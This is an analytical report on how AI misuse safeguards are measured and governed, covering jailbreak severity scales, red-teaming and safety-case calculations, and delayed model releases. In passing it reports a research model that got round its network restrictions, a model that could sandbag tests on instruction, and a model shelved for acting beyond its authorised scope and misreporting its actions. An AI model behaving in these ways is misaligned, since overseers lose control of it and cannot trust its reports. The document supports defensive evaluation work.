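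That explains why Sol resisted all 1,500 attacks while UK AISI kept breaking it. The institute's testers could adapt their attacks and see inside the safeguards. They also got the model to carry out long hacking tasks, while FAR.AI tested only text answers in a chat, with at most a scripted follow-up.

Anthropic and OpenAI may also have done well because FAR.AI had previously red-teamed safeguards at both companies, giving them a chance to fix the kinds of weakness FAR.AI's staff tend to find. This doesn't make the result wrong, since fixing weaknesses is the purpose of red-teaming, but a tester with different habits might find a smaller gap. It would be useful for another organisation to repeat the comparison with its own attacks.

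The leaderboard also doesn't measure how much a successful jailbreak would help an attacker. The grader checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but Timm and colleagues say they did not check whether the instructions would work.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned to sale, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0. Otherwise, the company adds the four scores to get a provisional level. It may raise that level, for instance if the weakness would take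 a long time to fix, but may not lower it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI safety, released version 1.0 of a similar scale in November. It rates each criterion from 0 to 3, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware.

| Criterion in the Forum's scale | Anthropic's equivalent | Forum rating of 0 | Forum rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
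| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | Works for one action or target only | Works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automatic attack |
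| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure severity and the other two measure likelihood, and the Forum combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how high or low the final rating can go.

Suppose government testers find a jailbreak that lets a public model discover unknown software flaws and write malware, both almost as well as it could without safeguards. The jailbreak scores 3 for both capability gain and scope. It scores 0 for discovery because the testers relied on privileged access to find it, and 0 for deployment because an expert has to guide the model throughout. The jailbreak is very serious but, for now, unlikely to reach criminals.

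A month later, somebody posts the jailbreak online with a program that runs the whole attack. Both likelihood scores rise to 3, and the developer has an emergency even though the model hasn't changed. If nobody fixes it, and a year later a free model can do the same work without a jailbreak, the capability gain score falls to 0, which lowers the overall rating.

Anthropic illustrates this moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew how to would have been serious. Today the same output would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

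A moving baseline makes sense for a team deciding what to fix first, but it can let one company's weak safeguards lower the rating of a jailbreak of another company's model. If several companies sell poorly guarded models, attackers can already get a lot of help, so a jailbreak of a better-guarded model adds less. The scale would measure the extra harm correctly, but the public might take a series of low scores to mean that safeguards had improved. The Forum does stress that a jailbreak rated 0 still needs attention through ordinary security practices.

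The rating also covers only the jailbreak, but the damage depends partly on where a company has installed the model. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as access to private data, as well as by the technique. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in an agent that can open customer records than in a chatbot with no access to anything.

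Version 1.0 is unfinished. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so neither would help rate a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a teenager.

### Developers grading their own failures

An obvious objection to both scales is that companies wrote them to judge failures of their own safeguards. In the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the executive director describes the Forum as industry-supported and lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic proposed its own scale just after the Fable 5 suspension, and based on Anthropic's account of that bypass, the scale would score it 0.

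Applying the scale is probably a bigger problem than writing it. The score depends largely on capability gain, which is judged by comparing what the jailbroken model did with what other tools can do. A developer that chooses the comparison tasks can lower the score by picking ones that older models also handle. It has good reason to do so, since a high score might lead to lost sales or another government order. Anthropic's rule against lowering the provisional level is sensible, but it doesn't prevent the initial score from being too low.

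A jailbreak that nobody reports gets no score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has direct experience of the problem and an interest in the solution. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which helps, but only for one model from one company.

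There is a reasonable case for letting the developer produce the first score. The developer has the unguarded model for comparison, knows which safeguards failed, and may need to decide within hours whether to suspend a product. Anthropic also argues that companies and governments need consistent terms for discussing a jailbreak. Without a shared scale, officials can call a bypass dangerous and the company can call it minor, and neither has to explain exactly where they disagree. With four published ratings, a critic could, for example, accept the rating for scope but challenge the one for capability gain by naming a task that no other model can do.

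That reply justifies having a common scale, but not letting the developer decide the final score. Although neither scale requires it, UK AISI or CAISI could rate the same jailbreak separately, and the developer could publish both sets of ratings and explain any differences.

Outsiders can already score some aspects of a jailbreak without the developer's help. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a formula from a bug bounty programme for AI models. It gives 25% of the weight to the share of companies affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to how well the jailbreak transfers between subjects, and 30% to the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers rated 80% for quality scores 6.95 out of 10. But the formula leaves out capability gain, so a jailbreak that extracts widely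 available information from many models could outscore one that unlocks an exceptional hacking ability in a single model.

Outside testers also have commercial ties. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. The tracker's first results partly support that claim, since an Nvidia model had the worst prompt-injection score. Gray Swan also lets others examine its results, which protects against bias better than a promise of independence does.

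Someone choosing between models would want several of these measures for the same deployed configuration, because each leaves out something important.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed set of requests blocked | How the safeguard handles known requests, and whether an update made that better or worse | Attackers who learn, new kinds of attack, and false positives unless the set includes harmless requests |
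| Success within a set number of tries | How much persistence helps an attacker | Attackers who keep going longer or use other methods |
| Hours of expert work | How long a skilled team needs to find a new attack | Differences in skill, luck and access between teams, and the ease of copying a finished jailbreak |
| Cost of a standard search | How models compare when they face the same attacks | Attacks outside the search, and whether the answers would work |
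| Severity rating | How much one known jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do | How many other jailbreaks exist, and any bias in the scoring |

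## The case a developer would have to make before release, and the evidence from use

Whether a developer should release a model depends on how strong its safeguards are, how much harm the model could do and how many people would try to do it. Block rates, expert hours and severity ratings describe only the strength of the safeguards. In February 2025, UK AISI published a procedure for making the release decision. That May, some of its staff and several outside researchers showed what a finished argument for release might look like.

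### Five steps

Under UK AISI's procedure, the developer starts by writing down what its safeguards must achieve. A usage policy usually tells customers what they may not do, such as launch cyberattacks. The institute wants the developer to turn that rule into a requirement that its safeguards prevent customers from using the model for such attacks. The requirement should also specify which attackers the safeguards must stop, since a filter that stops an amateur may not stop a criminal gang.

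The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that keep the others working over time. Next it collects evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. UK AISI sees value in showing that reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details. It also released a template of questions for developers to work through, according to the abstract of *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

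Much of this is common sense, but the order of the steps is useful. A developer that states its requirement first can't easily decide after testing what the tests were meant to prove.

The procedure doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A company could complete all five steps, record that an expert broke its safeguards in six hours, and conclude that six hours is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises this problem and presents the example safety case as one way to connect test results to a release decision.

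### Turning hours into risk

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose assistant could help a beginner cause a disaster if it had no safeguards. The developer's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a threshold. The developer has to choose that threshold, which might be a number of deaths a year or an amount of financial damage.

The attackers in this argument are novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant creates no serious risk in other ways, such as by helping experts.

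To measure the safeguards, specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order, and the developer records each person's progress over time. One red-teamer might get 5 of the 50 requests answered after 10 hours and 20 after 60 hours. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how close it is to the help an unguarded model would give.

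Account bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so the developer tests bans separately. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A different team estimates the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer then combines everyone's curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. The further it extends them, the more it has to guess about attacks nobody has tried.

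The uplift model converts these curves into risk. In simplified notation, the expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts and D is the expected damage from each success. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

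Safeguards affect the result by costing the attacker time:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker would make two requests a day, and 40 answers would give a 3% chance of success. An unguarded model would provide those answers in 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same 3% chance on day 80, and many attackers will have given up by then.

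This model treats a safeguard only as a delay. It assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but a real attacker might skip a blocked question and find the answer in a library. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can choose versions of them that overstate the risk.

### A hundred attackers

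To illustrate the argument with a simpler, invented example, suppose 100 people try to cause a particular harm. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding unaided and a 3% chance with an unguarded model. Safeguards deter 80 of them from using the model, so those 80 try unaided and still have a 1% chance, while the other 20 get past the safeguards and have the full 3% chance.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes |
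|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 1% | 1 |
| Unguarded model | 100 × 3% | 3 |
| Safeguards deter 80 people | 80 × 1% + 20 × 3% | 1.4 |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak, and safeguards deter only 10 | 10 × 1% + 90 × 3% | 2.8 |

The guarded model adds 0.4 expected successes, compared with 2 for the unguarded one, so the safeguards remove 80% of the added risk. If the developer has decided to accept no more than 0.5 additional successes, it can release the model.

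But the margin is thin. If the safeguards deter only 75 people, the uplift is exactly 0.5. If an unguarded model would give attackers a 5% chance instead of 3%, the uplift doubles to 0.8 even though the safeguards work just as well. The calculation also assumes that the same number of people try with or without the model. Ten people who try only because the model exists, and who all get past the safeguards, would add 0.3.

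Nobody can run an experiment to find most of these numbers, so the developer has to rely on expert estimates. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but warn that very cautious estimates could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The model is probably most useful for finding which estimate would change the decision. In this example, the developer should spend its next month checking how many people the safeguards deter.

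### Acting before the threshold

The imaginary developer makes three commitments. It won't release the assistant unless the estimated risk is below T. After release, it will keep red-teaming and let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. If it forecasts from the tests that risk will exceed T, it will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

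The developer therefore has to act on a forecast. In the example of 100 attackers, a company that waited until the uplift reached 0.5 would be too late, because more people would learn of the jailbreak while its engineers worked on a fix.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a one-month limit is short enough. Risk rises gradually because attackers partway through their attempts still have weeks or months of work left. With the settings in their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, and a developer would need to work out its own limit for each kind of harm.

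### Where the argument can fail

The calculation depends on the test requests resembling what attackers would ask, which is difficult when there are many ways to cause a harm. For malware, for example, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If red-teamers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get it with other tasks.

Test conversations also have to be similar in length to real ones. In July 2025, OpenAI was already using a set of test conversations, each with many turns, that it described as "representative of production data". A month later, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A test can therefore include many turns and still be much shorter than the conversations in which safeguards weaken.

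Customers must also get safeguards at least as strong as the ones the red team attacked. UK AISI could not confirm this for GPT-5.5, because the final version it received had a configuration problem. Even if the safeguards match at release, a later change could weaken them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly work against its developer, warns that results for one version give no guarantee about a slightly later one unless the developer controls its changes and repeats the tests.

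The red team has to be better than the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them for succeeding, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. They would also stop the developer from training its safeguards on the team's attacks, except through the routine repairs it makes in the live product. These rules are sensible, but the developer also has to keep testing after release. Being better than the average attacker isn't enough once the product is public, because a single talented outsider can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, a two-person team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

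A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Clymer and colleagues considered this unlikely to matter, partly because the models of the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A developer today would need new evidence. GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when testers told it to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that help people monitor AI systems. This part of the argument may still hold, because a model that hides things on instruction won't necessarily decide by itself to help a poisoner.

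Finally, repairs have to arrive in time, and a promise to fix problems within a month is worth little if nobody reads the reports. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to the August 2026 article on jailbreak disclosure that he wrote with Adam Gleave.

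Even a month is far too long for some cyberattacks. In a test that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research section of a well-protected simulated company network in every run it completed. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

UK AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and left the network without human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the model a better starting position than intended. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish report. The result therefore belongs in the part of the safety case that estimates what a model without safeguards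 could do, and does not measure how well OpenAI's safeguards work. But an attacker who found a way past them might finish within a day. To prevent harms this fast, the developer needs to stop the attack while it is happening, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

### What to look for after release

Once the product is in use, the developer and outsiders can check some of these assumptions. The most direct check is for outsiders to attack the live product, as Reuters did when it tested Grok after X had announced new limits. Reuters needed only ordinary accounts, but tests of safeguards against weapons or advanced hacking usually require more help from the developer, including permission to continue after the system would normally ban the tester.

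That help can stop, since UK AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The announcement followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute had also disclosed that Anthropic was giving nobody outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. During a gap in access, the last independent test result becomes less relevant as the product changes.

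Developers should retest after every update to the model, classifiers or settings, and whenever outsiders discover an important new kind of attack. A useful retest includes the old attacks, to check that earlier repairs still work, and new attacks designed for the updated version.

Bounty programmes also provide evidence, but the number of reports is easy to misread. A month with few reports may mean that the safeguards are strong, that the rewards are low, or that good researchers are staying away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws, so a lack of reports through those programmes does not show whether the companies' safeguards resist jailbreaks.

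OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover even flaws it has fixed. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the flaw is fixed would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers should be able to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to this proposal. It doesn't pay participants, but anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

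Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent organisation to publish how many jailbreaks people find in each model, how serious they are and how long each developer takes to fix them. The time should run from the first report until every affected user has the repaired version, and somebody should then test the repair by attacking it. Companies should also publish their slowest repairs, because a company that fixes nine flaws in a day and leaves the tenth open for a year has a median repair time of one day.

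False positives need the same continuing attention. A developer can take a random sample of blocked requests and have specialists judge how many were harmless. Complaints are a poor substitute because many people whose requests are wrongly blocked will reword them or use another product without complaining. The developer should break the results down by subject, since an overall rate of one in a thousand could hide a filter that makes the product useless for virologists.

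### Why missed cases are hard to count

A system can record each request that a safeguard blocks, but it can't distinguish a harmful request that gets through from any other conversation. A developer can therefore report that it blocked 50,000 harmful requests last month, but that figure means little without an estimate of how many it missed. The success rate would be about 99% if it missed 500, but only 50% if it missed 50,000.

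Reading a random sample of conversations is a poor way to find the dangerous ones a safeguard misses, because they are too rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and its safeguards miss ten dangerous ones. Staff who read 10,000 random conversations a day would expect to come across one of these misses only once every 100 days, and they would still have to recognise it. They would also have read a million private conversations to find it.

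The developer can search for misuse more efficiently with a better classifier or by following up suspicious accounts, but it will then mostly find the kinds it already knows how to recognise. In an analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. This is valuable information about the people it caught, but it does not show whether Anthropic caught most offenders or a small minority. If the number of banned accounts doubled the following year, that could mean more misuse or better detection.

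Comparing two independent sources would help estimate how many accounts a developer's monitoring misses, much as biologists estimate animal populations. Suppose the monitoring identifies 80 accounts involved in attacks, while victims and police identify 20, of which 12 are also on the developer's list. The monitoring caught 60% of the accounts that victims and police found. If it caught the same share of all accounts involved in attacks, there were about 133 in total and it missed about 53.

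The estimate is reliable only if the two sources find cases independently, and they probably don't. A skilled attacker is likely to escape both the developer and the victim, so the real number of misses could be much higher. Most victims also have no way to connect a break-in to a particular AI system.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected and responded to a real attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and investigated it over the next ten days. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

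The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the intrusions had succeeded. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, though the model sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented data, which slowed the attackers.

Claude's refusal training did not stop the group. According to Anthropic's full report, the group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This later safeguard worked only after the attackers had broken into several organisations. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

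This is good evidence that Anthropic can find and investigate a sophisticated attack. It is harder to judge how quickly the company acted, because it did not disclose when the campaign began. The investigation took ten days, but the attackers may have been active for much longer. Anthropic also published no test of whether the improved classifiers would catch a similar campaign sooner.

Outsiders could do little to check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who exposed the flaws in Recall, complained that it contained no "indicators of compromise", CyberScoop reported. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. Publishing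 the traces might also have revealed attacks that Anthropic had missed. The company says it shared information with affected organisations and industry partners, so some defenders may have received more than the public did.

The campaign would also fall outside the example safety case, which considers only novice attackers with less than $30,000. A developer could satisfy every part of that case without addressing the threat from a well-funded government team. The developer would need a separate argument for such attackers, probably one that relies more on detecting them than on making them give up.

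Similar attacks have since become more common among the groups Anthropic investigates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by anyone from suspected state groups to lone individuals. In one case, attackers used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks. This shows a limit of identity checks, since a developer may know who owns an account without knowing who is using it.

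Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in that period. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two of those months, and the report would not include misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. The company also chose its cases because they were notable, so readers can't use them to estimate how often misuse happens.

### A checklist

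Someone assessing an announcement can ask for the evidence below. A safeguard needs all the evidence listed for one stage before its developer can fairly claim the next.

| Stage | What the developer should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Promised | Which harm the safeguard should prevent, and by what kind of attacker |
| Promised | Which products it will cover, and by what date |
| Built | The safeguard running in every product and interface on that list |
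| Built | A record of the exact model, classifiers and settings in use |
| Tested | A pass mark that the developer set before testing began |
| Tested | Outside attacks on the deployed configuration, with the testers' hours, access and success rate |
| Tested | Requests and conversations that resemble real use, including harmless ones to measure false positives |
| Tested | New attacks on the repaired version, as well as the attacks that prompted the repairs |
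| Holding in use | Recent, dated results from outsiders who tested the live product |
| Holding in use | An estimate of harmful requests missed, with an explanation of how the developer looked for them |
| Holding in use | Bounty findings, and the time from each report to a working repair |
| Holding in use | Fresh tests after each update and each important new kind of attack |
| Holding in use | False positives in real traffic, separated by subject |

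## Releases held back, and what binds a developer to its promise

A developer that lacks this evidence can still release its product, because UK AISI's procedure and the example safety case are only advice. Even so, in 2026 OpenAI held back two models, and Meta said it had delayed a product, with each company setting its own conditions.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's condition came from its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which defines dangerous levels of ability and the protections each level requires. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter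 security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework also required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described wider pauses, made partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra could not resume until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that could block a model from internal use.

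The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and the release began two days later.

This is good evidence that a written rule can slow a company down. OpenAI had published the framework long before any of its models came near the top level, and it acted within a day of deciding that one might have reached it. But OpenAI also wrote the rule and judged for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI did not give the original release date. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release.

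After the release, OpenAI still limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to testers and planned to give vetted defenders access next. Ordinary customers faced more interruptions, some in work unrelated to security. Axios reported that if the safeguards flagged a task in ChatGPT, the user might be able to review it and continue, but a task sent through the API would stop.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, again only to vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Defenders outside the initial group had to wait, but OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing.

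### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the remark from the *Wall Street Journal*.

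The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But it was less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between this persistence and the risk of unauthorised action. An agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a job is more useful but also more likely to try something its user never allowed.

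This is the most convincing of the three delays. OpenAI gave up a scheduled product just before an event where it would normally show off new ones, over faults that many customers would have been slow to notice. But the press reports contain no scores or pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by 1 December. Comparing the two on the same evaluations would help show whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

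Eight days earlier, on 20 September, an incident had tested another of OpenAI's promises. A research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was in that class, staff missed the deadline less than five weeks after OpenAI announced it.

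OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, ITHome's Chinese report on OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That should help, but staff still have to decide quickly whether to give the order.

### Muse

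Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. On 15 September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had postponed Muse, its personal AI assistant, by several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He gave no original launch date, no condition that Muse had to meet and no test results. Meta may well have done valuable work in those months, but products also run late for ordinary reasons, and readers can't tell from his post whether safety work caused the delay.

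### Rules that a company can rewrite

OpenAI's framework slowed Astra because OpenAI left the relevant rule in place. Companies can change such rules, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have written theirs to take competition into account.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. The company argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones set the pace. In place of the pledge, the new version relies heavily on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

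The argument has some merit, since a pause at Anthropic doesn't make anyone else's model safer. But companies in a close race seldom have a significant lead, so the condition for pausing may rarely be met. A customer who chose Anthropic because of the old pledge now has a weaker one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions are that OpenAI first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

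This reasoning has a similar weakness to the moving baseline in the jailbreak severity scales, because the least careful company influences what the others require of themselves. OpenAI's conditions, particularly the public acknowledgement, limit this influence, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Rewriting a framework can also make it stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework again after finding that the existing version did not fully address risks during training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rule that nobody could revise would soon be out of date. Outsiders mainly need to know when and why a company changes a rule, and some laws now require companies to tell them.

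### What the law adds

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account. The laws differ in whether they require a safeguard to work or only an honest description of it.

| Law | Timing | Must the safeguard work? |
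|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Partly: the developer must reduce serious risks, with no fixed pass mark |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No, but the developer must follow its published framework and describe the risks truthfully |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No, its duties are close to California's |
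| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Not by itself, though audits add an outside check |
| US consumer law on deceptive claims | Long established | No, but claims about it must be true and have a reasonable basis |

The EU law comes closest to requiring working safeguards. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including adversarially, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A jailbreak does not automatically put the developer in breach, since the duty is to mitigate risk and no safeguard stops everything. The Commission would have to show that the developer's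 measures were inadequate, and the measurements needed to show this are still crude.

SB 53 mainly holds large developers to their own commitments. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that releases a model without first having outsiders attack its classifiers could be breaking the law, but only if it promised in its framework to do this before every release.

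Under SB 53 a developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. OpenAI has written a separate governance framework to meet both the Californian and the European rules, and expects that document to "continue to evolve" also. The California law would not have helped much with Snapchat's My AI or Grok's altered photographs, because those harms fall well short of its definition of catastrophe.

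The RAISE Act, as New York legislators passed it in 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments moved it towards California's less strict approach of publishing a framework and reporting incidents. Illinois' audits could add an outside check on what a company says it did, which both states lack. But if the auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company that carefully follows a weak framework will pass.

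US consumer law covers a wider range of products. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the FTC expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A company that advertised independent red-teaming when none took place would clearly be at legal risk. Promises about the future are harder to challenge, because an announcement may not have been deceptive if the developer sincerely planned the safeguard and then failed to build it. Claims such as "our strongest safeguards yet" are also hard to disprove, and may be true even if the safeguards are poor.

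In November California sued OpenAI, so courts may soon have to consider some of these questions. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Testing before release might have prevented the incidents, which a lawsuit brought afterwards can't do. But a developer that may have to explain its internal decisions in court has another reason to keep good records and take its testers' warnings seriously.

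### Voluntary outside checks

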